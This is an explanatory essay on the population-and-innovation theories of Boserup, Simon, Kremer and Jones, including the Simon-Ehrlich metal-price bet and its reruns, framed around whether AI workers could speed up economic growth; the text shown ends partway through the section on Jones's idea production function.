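# Population as a source of innovation: Boserup, Simon and the case that AI workers could speed up growth

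## Boserup: how population growth changes farming

In 1798 the English clergyman Thomas Malthus argued that the food supply determines how many people can live. A given farming technology can feed only a certain number of people, called the Malthusian limit. A better technology raises the limit, but it makes people richer only for a while, because population grows until income per person falls back to its old level. On this account, inventions arise independently of population, more or less by luck, and population grows in response.

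Ester Boserup and Julian Simon both argued that population growth drives improvements in production, rather than the reverse, but they gave different reasons. Boserup's *The Conditions of Agricultural Growth* (1965) argued that population growth causes scarcity, which makes people adopt more productive uses of land (the pressure mechanism). Simon argued in 1981 that more people produce more ideas, because each of them may invent something (the numbers mechanism). Writers often cite the two together, but a society could have either without the other, because hardship can make people adopt methods they already know, and people can have new ideas without hardship. The difference matters again now that economists ask whether AI workers, meaning running copies of AI systems that do work a person would otherwise do, could speed up growth as extra people may once have done.

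### Fallow, tools and land rights

Boserup, a Danish economist who had worked for the United Nations in Geneva and then on farming in India, thought that the classical economists had misdescribed agriculture. They wrote while European settlers were filling the Americas, so they thought farmers could grow more food either by clearing new land or by working existing fields harder. But many farmers had no permanent fields. They cropped a plot for a year or two, then moved on and left it fallow (unsown, so that the soil could recover). Land that looked empty to colonial officers was often someone's fallow land. Boserup therefore stopped dividing land into cultivated and uncultivated, and asked instead how often farmers crop a given piece of it. Intensification, which means getting more food from the same land each year, then consists largely of shortening the fallow. She distinguished five systems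 of farming by how often the land is cropped.

| System | Fallow | Typical tools | What keeps the soil fertile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest fallow | 20 to 25 years | Axe, fire, perhaps a digging stick | Ash from the burnt forest |
| Bush fallow | 6 to 10 years | Hoe | Less ash, plus leaves and turf from the bush |
| Short fallow | 1 to 2 years | Plough and draught animals | Droppings, human waste |
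| Annual cropping | A few months | Plough or hoe, sometimes irrigation | Manure, compost, crops that add nitrogen |
| Multi-cropping | Little or none | As above, often with irrigation | Several of these methods at once |

The tools farmers need depend on the vegetation they clear. After a forest fire the soil is loose and free of weeds, so people sow straight into the ash and have no use for a hoe. If they return after eight years, they find only bush, which leaves less ash when burned, and the ground needs hoeing. If they return sooner still, they find grass, whose roots survive both fire and hoe. A plough is then almost indispensable. It is also usable, because the tree roots that would have stopped it are gone and there is grass to feed the animals that pull it. People who farm with digging sticks may therefore know about ploughs but have no use for them. In parts of Africa where farmers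 had no suitable animals, they avoided the grass stage by cropping bush plots for up to eight years in a row. Further population growth would then push them directly to annual cropping or beyond.

Land rights also change as fallow periods shorten. Under forest fallow, every member of the group has a general right to clear a plot somewhere in its territory, and few people want to return to the plot they used a decade ago. As good plots become scarce, families return to their old ones earlier to keep their claim. They begin to pledge plots to one another, on condition that the owner can reclaim them, and the chief has less land to hand out. Boserup held that private property develops gradually as these claims strengthen, and not in one step from land that was free to all.

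### Why farmers refuse methods they already know

Short fallows and dense populations go together, but this correlation doesn't show which causes the other. Malthus's followers could reply that better farming came first and population growth followed, and Boserup conceded that historical records often cannot show the order. (Ronald Lee later included both directions of causation in a single model.) She therefore compared how much food farming systems produced per hour of work. If a more intensive system produced more food per hour and needed little investment, farmers would adopt it as soon as they heard of it, whatever the population density. If it produced less food per hour, they would wait until crowding left them no choice, and population growth would be the cause of the change. Her argument therefore depends heavily on her claim that intensification raises output per hectare but lowers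 output per hour.

In an example with invented numbers, a village holds 1,050 hectares, each family eats 1,500 kg of grain a year, and everyone knows both of the following farming systems.

| | Forest fallow | Annual cropping |
|---|---|---|
| Harvests from a plot | 1 in 21 years | 1 a year |
| Grain per cropped hectare | 1,500 kg | 1,000 kg |
| Work per cropped hectare | 500 hours | 800 hours |
| Grain per hour | 3 kg | 1.25 kg |
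| Grain per hectare of territory, per year | 71 kg | 1,000 kg |
| Families the village can feed | 50 | 700 |
| Work per family, per year | 500 hours | 1,200 hours |

When the village has 40 families, they refuse an adviser's recommendation to crop annually, and with good reason, because each family would have to work 700 more hours for the same amount of food. With 60 families, forest fallow can no longer feed everyone. Without inventing anything, the village starts cropping about 16 hectares every year and can keep the rest under forest fallow. Average work rises from 500 hours per family to about 625. The two systems now exist side by side, as Boserup reported from many real places. In Sweden, some farmers were still burning forest plots at the end of the First World War, some 3,000 years after the plough had reached the country.

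Boserup's empirical data are too patchy to fully support her argument. Farm surveys from Bombay gave 39 days of labour per hectare for unirrigated wheat and 106 for irrigated wheat, but without matching yields these figures do not establish that output per hour fell. She wrote that she was "very far from having sufficient material" and relied in part on reasoning about which tasks each farming system adds. She estimated that the Bemba, in what is now Zambia, did one to two hours of farm work a day, averaged over the year, whereas a survey of Chinese farmers in the 1930s found them idle for only 1.7 months of the year. When a population grows, people with spare time can work longer to feed themselves before they have to eat less.

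Boserup gave the same explanation for the many cases in which farmers turned down ploughs, animals and canal water offered by colonial and later governments. The farmers often said that the new method meant too much work. These refusals fit her theory, but they also fit other explanations. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Changes in shifting cultivation in Africa* lists poor returns to labour alongside insecure tenure, the risk of a failed harvest, lack of capital and lack of access to markets. For example, a tenant whose landlord would collect the gain has reason to refuse even a method that saves work.

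### Adopting a method and inventing one

Almost all of Boserup's evidence is about farmers adopting methods that were already known. Her main European example is the agricultural revolution of the eighteenth century, when farmers replaced fallow with rotations that included fodder crops, some of them legumes, which add nitrogen to the soil. She pointed out that Mediterranean farmers had used such rotations in antiquity and that Flemish farmers were growing turnips in the thirteenth century. In her view, farmers left this knowledge unused for centuries because natural grazing was still plentiful and they didn't want the extra work. Older histories had instead treated the revolution as a burst of invention that then allowed population to grow.

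The cases where population fell, or where people moved to emptier land, may be Boserup's best evidence, because the farmers knew intensive methods but were no longer under population pressure to use them. German and Italian colonists in southern Brazil came from countries with relatively advanced farming, but many of them, or their descendants, gave up the plough and crop rotation. Governments in Ceylon, India, Tanganyika and Vietnam resettled skilled farmers on larger holdings as models for their neighbours, but the farmers dropped their intensive methods.

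Japan between about 1600 and 1850 is harder for Boserup's theory to explain. The historian Thomas Smith, whose account she used, agreed that known techniques were spreading but rejected population growth as the cause, because most of the growth came before 1725 and most of the change in methods came afterwards. Boserup answered that farming may have had spare capacity in 1600 and that the new methods became indispensable only when population reached a critical density. She may be right, but this is difficult to test because she also held that no general rule predicts the density at which farmers will take up the plough.

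Economists other than Boserup claimed that scarcity leads to inventions as well as their adoption. Hayami and Ruttan (1984), in *The Green Revolution*, argued that changes in the relative scarcity of resources induced the development of modern rice and wheat varieties in Asia. Barbier (1998) describes this "induced innovation" theory as covering both discovery and adoption, and adds that the effect of population-driven intensification on income per person is less clear. The theory depends on plant breeders and research stations responding to scarcity, whereas a village can shorten its fallow without either.

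### Field tests

Turner and Ali (1996) found that smallholders in Bangladesh, a country with very little land per person and widespread poverty, raised production significantly between 1950 and 1986 by farming more intensively. According to some sources, the share of people below the poverty line also fell. These findings count against a simple Malthusian forecast. They are weaker evidence that population pressure caused the gains, because new rice and wheat varieties reached Asia in the same decades, and better seed can raise harvests whether or not land is scarce.

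Turner and other colleagues had earlier compared 29 groups of subsistence farmers in the tropics and found that cropping frequency rose with population density. *Exploring Agricultural Livelihood Transitions with an Agent-Based Virtual Laboratory* reproduced a similar curve with simulated farmers who divided their labour and land in response to demand for food. This mechanism can therefore generate the pattern. But Malthus's account also predicts it, so the tests of labour productivity matter more.

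Hunt (2000), in *Labor Productivity and Agricultural Development*, set a "decline thesis", which is Boserup's, against a "rise thesis", and compared two ways of growing rice in Asia. Swidden farmers cut and burn vegetation on hillsides, plant with a pointed stick, weed by hand and then leave the plot for years. Sawah farmers crop flat valley land every year, using animal-drawn ploughs, irrigation and transplanted seedlings. The decline thesis implies that sawah should produce less rice per hour. According to *Provisioning an Early City*, a study of farming at Angkor in Cambodia, Hunt found that irrigated rice produces much more, both per hour and per hectare.

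This seriously weakens the general claim, though the comparison is imperfect. Hunt notes that land form and technology differ between the two systems, so a ratio of total output to labour mixes their effects together. Boserup had asked a narrower question about what happens in the fairly short run when the same people on the same territory shorten their fallow, using tools of the same quality. She also allowed that farmers may put off a method that pays well per hour if it first requires heavy investment, as levelled, irrigated fields plausibly do. Population growth could still be the trigger in that case, but farmers would have delayed because of the investment needed to build the fields, not because each hour of work in them returned less.

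Nakano (2014), in *An essay on the Boserupian model with particular emphasis on labour input*, came closer to her question by staying within one crop and one family of methods, upland rice on swidden plots in Southeast Asia. Nakano first derived how fallow should depend on density, and the logic is easy to rebuild. Suppose that farmers crop a plot for c years and rest it for f years, that each person needs h hectares under crop, and that D people live on each hectare of territory. The share of land under crop, c/(c + f), must then equal hD, which gives

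f = c/(hD) − c.

In a hypothetical example, farmers crop each plot for one year before leaving it fallow, and each person needs a quarter of a hectare under crops. When the population rises from 20 to 40 people per square kilometre, the fallow shortens from 19 years to 9. A further rise to 80 shortens it only to 4. Most of the reduction in fallow should therefore happen early in a population's growth, long before the land looks crowded.

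The labour data are less clear. Across all 17 cases, longer fallows were not associated with higher output per unit of labour, most likely because local conditions obscured the effect. Nakano then split the cases into eight from the equatorial zone and nine from the monsoon zone. The trend Boserup predicted roughly appeared in each, and it became statistically significant in the monsoon zone once two outliers were removed, leaving seven cases. Because this result depends on the split and on dropping two of nine cases, it is little more than a reason to collect more data. Together with Hunt's comparison, it suggests that falling output per hour is at best a tendency among similar farms in similar climates.

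### When pressure ruins the land or the farmer

Boserup accepted that growing populations can destroy their soil, and that in the past they may have ruined more land than they improved. Her main exception is people who don't know how to fertilise their fields. They shorten the fallow but change nothing else, so yields fall and they must either starve or migrate. Colonial governments created a similar problem when they took "empty" fallow land for settlers and plantations, forcing cultivators to overwork what was left.

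The number of people that long-fallow farming can support is uncertain. FAO cites one estimate of at most 56 people per square kilometre, and another that a district of Ivory Coast with 83 people per square kilometre could reach 123 without damage. Where population exceeds the local limit, farmers who cannot get manure or afford fertiliser are likely to degrade their soil. In the Ikale region of south-western Nigeria, where population grew at about 7 per cent between 1952 and 1963, a geographer found a crisis developing between people and land. The geographer expected some farmers to turn to tree crops, trade and wage work, and others to leave for the cities. *Farm forests, seasonal hunger, and biomass poverty*, a paper on the Ethiopian Highlands, describes how farmers who grow only annual cereals with few inputs are trapped in a cycle of degraded land and yearly hunger.

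Short fallows do not always do harm. *A fresh look at shifting cultivation* found that fallow length only weakly predicted yields in Malaysia and Indonesia, where drought, floods and pests mattered more. Ickowitz (2011), in *Shifting cultivation and forest pressure in Cameroon*, found that fallows in the forest region were not yet short enough to reduce yields. In Machakos, Kenya, farmers under growing pressure adopted new seed and fertiliser and spent part of the proceeds on conserving soil and water, which reversed earlier damage. *Can economic and environmental benefits associated with agricultural intensification be sustained at high population densities?* reports that critics of the Machakos case argue that other influences may explain the gains.

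Even where the soil does not degrade, farmers may not be better off. Studies of smallholders in sub-Saharan Africa, which *Provisioning an Early City* reviews, generally find that farms in more densely populated districts use more fertiliser but are smaller and earn less. *Agricultural intensification*, which covers six African countries, explains that each person has less land and that the extra harvest must also cover the cost of more labour, oxen and purchased inputs.

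Boserup declined to call intensification economic growth. She expected true growth, with rising output per hour, to come later and only in some cases, once dense settlement had made roads, towns, schools and specialised trades worth having and people had grown used to regular work. Farmers also had to invest in the land, and she doubted that communities both crowded and growing fast could always make the necessary investments. Cheap imported food could also weaken the incentive to intensify, and young people could leave for the city instead of working harder at home. Pressure to intensify does not have to come from population growth either. She noted that ancient societies with intensive farming generally got the extra labour from slaves and captives.

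Boserup's labour argument applies to pre-industrial farming, because tractors and chemical fertiliser can raise output per hectare and per hour together. In *Ester Boserup's Legacy on Sustainability*, Fischer-Kowalski, Reenberg and colleagues (2014) conclude that her emphasis on gradual change led her to underestimate the effect of fossil fuels on agriculture.

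## Simon: more people, more ideas, and the bet with Ehrlich

Julian Simon, an economist at the University of Maryland, was more hopeful than Boserup about what follows a shortage. In her account, farmers feed more people from the same land, but often by working longer for each kilogram of grain. Simon held that a shortage of copper or oil ends with the resource cheaper than before. He made this case in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981) and revised it for *The Ultimate Resource 2* (1996). Both editions also rely on the numbers mechanism, which doesn't depend on a shortage.

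### How a shortage could lower prices

Simon set out the price mechanism in *Population Growth, Natural Resources, and Future Generations*, a chapter of the revised edition. More people and higher incomes increase demand for a resource, which raises its price. The higher price gives inventors and businesses a reason to look for new deposits, cheaper methods and substitutes. Many of those who try fail and bear the loss. Simon argued that in a free society some eventually succeed, and that the price then falls below its starting point.

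The last step is the hardest to justify. In an example with invented numbers, copper sells for $2 a kilogram. Demand grows, miners turn to poorer ore, and the price rises to $3. Engineers now have more reason to invest in a better way of treating poor ore, because copper sells for more and buyers want more of it. If the new process cuts the cost to $1.50 a kilogram, competition will eventually bring the price down to about that level, and miners can keep using the process after the shortage has passed. But if it cuts the cost only to $2.50, copper will still be more expensive than it was at the start. Economic logic allows either result. Simon conceded this for energy, calling the long-run effect of population on scarcity "theoretically indeterminate". He relied instead on historical evidence that raw material prices had fallen over the long run while population grew.

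He also measured a resource by the price of what it does for people, not by the tonnes left in the ground. People want copper wire because it carries signals, and glass fibre can carry them too. This is why he refused to call resources finite, which many of his critics found absurd.

Simon used a story about castaways to separate the effect of demand from the effect of extra minds. Alpha Crusoe lives alone on an island until Gamma arrives. Copper then becomes harder for Alpha to get, and Alpha's child would probably be better off if Gamma had never come. Later generations gain because greater demand for copper pushes the islanders to find new methods, and because there are more people who might think of one. Simon thought the extra people were perhaps the more important reason. Demand can also rise without them, as when a population stays the same size but grows richer.

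### More minds at work

In *Population's Effects on Technology and Productivity*, another chapter of the 1996 book, Simon wrote that improvements come from minds, and "a human mind is seldom found apart from a human body". He concluded that the amount of improvement depends on how many people there are to use their minds. The English economist William Petty had made the same point in 1682, when he remarked that one is more likely to find an ingenious person among 4 million people than among 400.

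Simon thought ordinary workers produced new ideas as well as scientists. His examples include a dispatcher who finds a better way to deploy ten taxis, a supermarket clerk who wraps meat faster, and two men in Illinois who combined their ideas into a motorised machine for lifting plasterboard. If small improvements like these account for much of economic progress, the people who might contribute to it far outnumber researchers.

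Simon's evidence was suggestive but not strong. He noted that metalworking civilisations did not arise in Australia or in North America before Columbus, where people were few and scattered, but conceded that this was not solid statistical evidence. He also pointed out that discoveries came faster in the twentieth century than in earlier centuries, when fewer people were alive. But people in the twentieth century were also richer and better schooled, and had more knowledge to build on. He quoted the physicist Hans Bethe, who said that a lack of highly trained workers was holding back nuclear fusion, but this supports training physicists at least as much as it supports having more children.

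Simon thought that a larger population also makes each discovery more valuable, because more people can use it. He calculated that the invention of agriculture was worth less, at the time, than computer games are worth today. This result depends heavily on discounting, which gives less weight to later benefits. At 2 per cent a year, a benefit 1,000 years away counts for less than a hundred-millionth of its size, so the calculation leaves out nearly everything that agriculture later made possible. Simon's point about the number of users does not depend on this calculation.

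### Why China and India did not lead

One objection to Simon is that if more people produce more ideas, China and India should have led the world in technology. Simon explained the past separately, but for his own time he answered that both countries were poor and could educate only a small share of their people. Even so, India had one of the world's largest scientific communities because it had so many people.

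Simon turned to the Scottish philosopher David Hume to explain why they had not grown rich centuries earlier. Hume argued that free government leads to law, law to security, security to curiosity, and curiosity to knowledge. Europe consisted of many neighbouring states that traded and competed, which limited the power of any one ruler, whereas China was a single empire under one law. Simon added that people innovate more when they can pursue opportunities and keep what they earn from them.

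This answer is reasonable, but it greatly weakens the claim about numbers. Suppose one country has 100 million people, half of them with schooling, and another has 500 million, 5 per cent of them with schooling. The first has 50 million educated people and the second has 25 million, so the smaller country may well produce more inventions. The larger country could double its educated population by doubling its total population or by raising the schooled share to 10 per cent, and the second way adds no one to feed. Population size then matters only when schooling and freedom are equal, and it is a poor guide to which country will lead.

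Simon insisted that he had never claimed anything else. The demographer Nathan Keyfitz had written that on Simon's theory the squatter colonies of Mexico City ought to be very creative. In *My Critics and I*, the epilogue to the revised edition, Simon called this a vulgar form of his argument. He cited a comparison of countries he had made with a colleague named Love, in which scientific output rose with population once they held income per person constant as a stand-in for education. This is weak support, because a country with twice as many people and the same income per person will usually have about twice as many scientists. Unless researchers measure freedom and schooling independently, they can also explain away any populous country that falls behind by blaming bad institutions.

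### The bet

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, had become famous with *The Population Bomb* (1968), which warned that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s and 1980s. According to Econlib, he predicted in 1974 "a genuine age of scarcity" before 1985. Simon publicly offered to bet $10,000 that raw materials whose prices governments did not control would not become more expensive in the long run. Whoever accepted could choose the materials and the date.

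Ehrlich accepted, together with the environmental scientist John Holdren and the ecologist John Harte. They chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon reduced the stake to $1,000, or $200 for each metal, and they signed a contract in October 1980. Simon would pay the difference if the metals cost more in September 1990 than in September 1980, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich's group would pay it if they cost less.

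All five metals became cheaper in real terms, based on figures from Human Progress' *The Most Important Check in Economics* and the inflation rate inferred from the amount of the cheque. The payment depended on the cost of the whole basket.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cost of the basket in September 1980 | $1,000 |
| Cost of the same quantities in September 1990 | $1,004 |
| What the basket would have cost in 1990 if it had kept pace with inflation of about 58 per cent | $1,580 |
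| Difference, which Ehrlich paid | $576.07 |

The basket's real price therefore fell by about 36 per cent. Hannah Ritchie writes in Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) that the $1,000 basket dropped by $576, but the $576 payment was in 1990 dollars and the $1,000 was in 1980 dollars. In 1980 dollars the loss was about $365, which fits Ritchie's figures for each metal: tin and tungsten fell by more than 60 per cent, copper by about a fifth, and nickel and chromium only slightly.

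Simon took the greater financial risk. Emmett and Grabowski, in *Better lucky than good* (2022), treat the bet as a short sale, a trade that profits when an asset's price falls. Simon's possible loss had no upper limit, while Ehrlich's group could lose at most the full value of the basket.

### Luck and the choice of dates

Simon may have won because the bet began in 1980, when metal prices were unusually high. Meadows (1991), an environmental scientist who co-wrote *The Limits to Growth*, reported the view that an oil shock had made metals more expensive to produce, and that prices then fell as oil became cheaper and the world economy stagnated.

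Several researchers have rerun the bet with other dates. In *Luck or skill* (2010), Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski started a new bet in every year from 1900 to 1998. In Human Progress' *Luck or Insight* (2020), Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy did much the same up to 2019, but measured prices by how long a blue-collar worker must work to buy the metals. Ritchie compared the price of each metal separately at the beginning and end of every decade.

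| Rerun | Bets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues, ten years | 99 | Ehrlich wins 61.6% |
| Kiel and colleagues, 25 years | 84 | Ehrlich wins 59.5% |
| Pooley and Tupy, prices in hours of work | 110 | Simon wins 54.2% |
| Pooley and Tupy, without war years | 73 | Simon wins 69.9% |
| Our World in Data, each metal in each decade | Five per decade | About even |

These percentages don't settle the argument. The 99 bets overlap, so they contain only about ten separate decades of evidence. Kiel and colleagues also found that Ehrlich would have gained 12.8 per cent on an average ten-year bet, but he could make a profit even if prices had no upward trend. If a metal's price alternates between $100 and $200, it gains 100 per cent with each rise but loses only 50 per cent with each fall. For the same reason, one metal that doubles in price outweighs another that halves, which favours Ehrlich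 when the bet is on a basket of metals rather than on each metal separately.

Pooley and Tupy's choices favour Simon. Hourly pay rose so much over the period that workers can now buy almost anything with fewer hours of work. Measured in hours of work, the basket became 87 per cent cheaper between 1900 and 2019, so workers can afford more metal, but metal did not necessarily become cheaper compared with other goods. Pooley and Tupy drop war years because the original contract would have lapsed if the United States had been at war when it ended. But they count the War on Terror as a war, and so exclude much of the commodity boom of the 2000s.

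Longer periods are a better test, because both men made claims about the long run. Ritchie found that the real prices of the five metals had changed little since 1900, though chromium had been somewhat more expensive in recent decades. Annual production had risen about 40-fold for copper and 250-fold for nickel. Such stable prices are hard to reconcile with Ehrlich's expectation that rising demand would exhaust supplies and drive prices up. They also fall short of Simon's claim that resources end up cheaper than before.

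*The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* (Kirchner, 2025) extends the comparison to 2024, using an index of 42 commodities compiled by the economist David Jacks. The index was lower in real terms in 2024 than in 1980, though copper and chromium were more expensive. Of the metals in the bet, however, only copper and nickel were cheaper in 2024 than in 1900, a result Kirchner attributes largely to China's industrialisation and the war in Ukraine. Jacks's data also show a modest upward trend since 1950. Kirchner still thinks the record fits Simon better than Ehrlich. The figures are strong evidence against a steep rise in prices, but they do not establish a lasting fall.

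### Ehrlich's reply and the second bet

Ehrlich said the bet meant nothing. He compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and reports that all is well as he passes the tenth floor. He still expected metals to become more expensive, but he was more worried that the planet was losing its ability to absorb the damage people do. Simon replied that Ehrlich's group had been eager to bet in 1980, when they said they would accept his offer "before other greedy people jump in".

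Ehrlich conveniently changed the subject, but he identified a real gap in Simon's theory. The price mechanism works only for things that people buy and sell. Nobody owns the atmosphere's capacity to absorb carbon dioxide, so unless governments charge for emissions, no price rises to reward inventors as that capacity is used up. Meadows pointed out that the prices of the metals also leave out much of the environmental damage from mining. She reported the argument that Ehrlich should have bet on a physical measure, such as ore quality or the effort needed to find more.

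Simon offered to repeat the original bet, at one point for $20,000, and Ehrlich declined. In 1995 Simon told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that every measure of material and environmental welfare had improved. Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider then proposed a bet on 15 indicators. Collins's *The Simon-Ehrlich bet* lists temperature, carbon dioxide levels, arable land and sulphur dioxide emissions among them. Simon refused, saying that he would bet on athletes' performances at the next Olympics, but that this proposal was like betting on the condition of the track. He wanted to bet on how people fared, such as how long they lived.

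Each man would have done better on the measures he chose. Kirchner calls the results for Ehrlich and Schneider's indicators mixed. A later evaluation, quoted in *Truth Serum*, found that Simon would have lost on only one of his preferred indicators, the skin cancer rate. World life expectancy, for instance, rose from 66.1 years in 1994 to 68.7 in 2004. Simon's distinction between welfare and physical conditions makes sense, but he had claimed that every measure of *environmental* welfare was improving, and some of the indicators he refused were directly relevant to that claim.

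Simon died in 1998. Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, aged 93 (Stanford, *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died*, 2026). Dorling (*Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, 2026) credits him with alerting the public to environmental decline, but adds that his overemphasis on population growth influenced oppressive policies in some countries.

### Why metal prices cannot test the numbers mechanism

The bet could not have shown that more people produce more ideas, though writers who admire Simon often treat it as proof. World population grew by about 850 million between 1980 and 1990, but the children born in those years were at most ten when the bet ended. Any inventors who helped make metals cheaper in the 1980s had been born long before the bet began.

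Metal prices can also fall without any new ideas, for example in a recession or when energy becomes cheaper. They can also rise even while the number of inventors is growing. China's industrialisation pushed up metal prices in the 2000s, while the country was training many more scientists and engineers. To test whether larger populations produce more ideas, economists need to compare populations of different sizes, over periods long enough for the additional people to grow up and invent something.

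## Kremer and Jones: growth models in which people produce ideas

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer combined Simon's claim that more people produce more ideas with Malthus's claim that technology limits population. He concluded that population growth should speed up as population rises, and compared this prediction with estimates of world population over the last million years. Another economist, Charles Jones, later changed the formula for how people produce ideas, because the number of researchers in modern economies has risen many times over without growth speeding up.

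### Nonrival ideas

Both models depend on ideas being nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use the same idea at once. Only one farmer at a time can use a plough, but every farmer can use its design. Suppose that every thousand people come up with one useful idea per decade. A country of 10,000 people then gets 10 new ideas a decade, and a country of a million gets 1,000. People in the larger country are no more inventive, but each of them can use a hundred times as many new ideas. By contrast, a hundred times as much grain shared among a hundred times as many people leaves each person with the same amount.

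### How Kremer derived accelerating growth

In Kremer's model, people work a fixed amount of land. If A is the level of technology and L the number of people, their output is

Y = A × L^(1−θ),

where θ is land's share of output. With θ at one third, twice as many people on the same land produce only about 59 per cent more, so income per person, A × L^(−θ), falls by about a fifth. Population settles at the Malthusian limit, where A × L^(−θ) is back at its old level. For income to stay there, L^θ must rise in step with A, so

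growth rate of L = (growth rate of A) / θ.

With θ at one third, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports about 3 per cent more people.

Kremer also assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however large the population, and that inventions improve technology by a percentage and not by a fixed amount. If g is each person's research productivity, then

growth rate of A = g × L,

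and combining the two equations gives

growth rate of L = gL/θ.

The growth rate of population is therefore proportional to population itself. For example, if a population takes 1,000 years to double, it then grows twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 500 years and the one after that 250. The doubling times never add up to more than 2,000 years, so the formula gives an infinite population by a definite date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this type to 2,000 years of population estimates and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Kremer presumed they were joking. The date has now passed, and population growth began to slow within about a decade of their article.

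### Need or numbers

Ronald Lee had already combined Malthus with Boserup in 1988. In Lee's model, higher income makes population grow, and a larger population makes technology advance faster. Lee justified the second link with Boserup's argument that population pressure drives technological change. Kremer objected that income and the pace of technological change rose together over most of history. If need drives invention, people should have tried less hard to invent as they became richer.

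This is a good argument against need as the main cause of modern invention. It is weaker for earlier periods, because income per person doesn't rise in Kremer's simplified model. It also does not address Boserup's claim that crowded farmers adopt methods they already know. We cannot use world population figures to tell the two mechanisms apart, because either could make technology advance faster as population grows. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, credits the same link in Lee's model to the economist Simon Kuznets, who thought that a larger population contains more geniuses.

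Kremer also answered the objection about China and India that Simon had faced. Ideas cross borders, so a populous country need not be rich. Belgium had fewer people than Zaire but could use inventions from much of the world. He accepted that crowding can make people poorer and that poor people may invent less. But with land's share at one third, extra people would reduce total invention only if each person's chance of inventing rose faster than the cube of income. Over the long run, population grew because technology had improved, so the additional people did not make everyone poorer.

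### A million years of population estimates

To test the formula, Kremer compared the population at the start of each of 37 periods between 1,000,000 BC and 1990 with its growth rate during that period. Each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more growth a year. Population accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in growth rates, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the formula requires.

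| Period starting in | Population | Growth per year on the fitted line | Estimated growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| 1600 | 545 million | 0.28% | 0% |
| 1800 | 900 million | 0.47% | 0.58% |
| 1930 | 1.99 billion | 1.04% | 1.08% |
| 1960 | 3.02 billion | 1.58% | 2.02% |
| 1980 | 4.45 billion | 2.33% | 1.81% |

The large miss after 1600 reflects the Thirty Years' War and the fall of the Ming dynasty. The miss after 1980 matters more because no catastrophe explains it.

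The fit is less impressive than 92 per cent suggests. The result is dominated by the 11 of the 37 periods that begin in 1800 or later, when population and growth were far higher than before. When Kremer gave more weight to longer periods, the R² fell to 0.62, though the slope barely changed. Three other sets of population estimates gave slopes between 0.50 and 0.82.

Kremer also considered whether technology could have sped itself up, with each idea making the next one easier and population only growing in response. To match the population figures, a doubling of technology would have to multiply its growth rate by eight. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise by nearly that much.

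### Regions cut off by rising seas

Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges that had joined several parts of the world. If the separated regions started with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more people and should have advanced faster.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
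| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 |

Kremer found that the regions ranked in the same order by technology in 1500 as by land area. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers, and Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower. Four regions can be ranked in 24 ways, so if population made no difference, the chance of this match was 1 in 24.

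This test can distinguish Simon's mechanism from Boserup's, which the world figures cannot do. If the regions were equally crowded at the start, their people were under equal pressure to find new methods, and only the number of possible inventors differed. But there are only four cases, and a larger landmass also has more species to domesticate and a wider range of climates. Kremer's model also fits the ranking of the regions better than the sizes of the differences between them. When he chose the research productivity that reproduced the Old World's density, his formula predicted only about a sixth of the estimated density of the Americas. Matching the Old World's density also required research productivity about six times higher than the world figures had implied, though he thought underestimates of the population in 10,000 BC might explain part of the gap.

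### Steady acceleration or a few jumps

Most of the ancient population figures are guesses. Ben Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Kremer had argued that random errors would tend to hide the relationship he found, because an estimate that is too low makes the growth that follows look too fast. That is true on average, but an error at one important date can make growth appear to accelerate. On Kremer's figures, population grew by 0.037 per cent a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1, and by 0.073 per cent a year between AD 1 and 1600. If 255 million people were alive in AD 1 instead of Kremer's 170 million, the two rates become 0.042 and 0.047 per cent, and the acceleration almost disappears.

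Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, studied world output instead of population and allowed for random shocks such as epidemics. He estimated that since 10,000 BC each doubling of output has raised its growth rate by about 46 per cent. This is smaller than the proportional increase in Kremer's formula, but any increase of this kind makes output infinite if it continues, and the median date for this in Roodman's model is 2047. He did not expect this to happen, but concluded that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest and could either speed up greatly or collapse.

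Garfinkel agreed that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution but thought a one-off transition from slow to fast growth explained the data at least as well as steady acceleration. A commenter on the essay replied that throwing out bad data also removes evidence against steady acceleration, and that a model with several separate growth rates should fit better even if it is wrong, because it has more numbers to adjust. *A note on historical economic growth* calls the record a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with acceleration.

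If growth has risen with the size of the economy for 12,000 years, a further rise would continue the pattern, but if growth jumped once or twice, the jumps may have had causes that will not recur. The data since 1500 are better and show a clear acceleration. However, schooling, trade, science and the use of coal also expanded during those centuries, so population need not have been the cause.

### Jones's change to the formula

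Kremer's simplest formula fails in the twentieth century. If technology grew at the rate g × L, doubling the number of researchers would double its growth rate. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in the working-paper version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that research effort in the United States had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had fallen somewhat. Jones had noticed the same problem in the 1990s and proposed a more general idea production function:

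growth rate of A = g × L^λ × A^(−β).

Here L is the number of researchers. The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up the production of ideas, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder each further percentage improvement becomes as ideas accumulate. Kremer's simple version has λ = 1 and β = 0.

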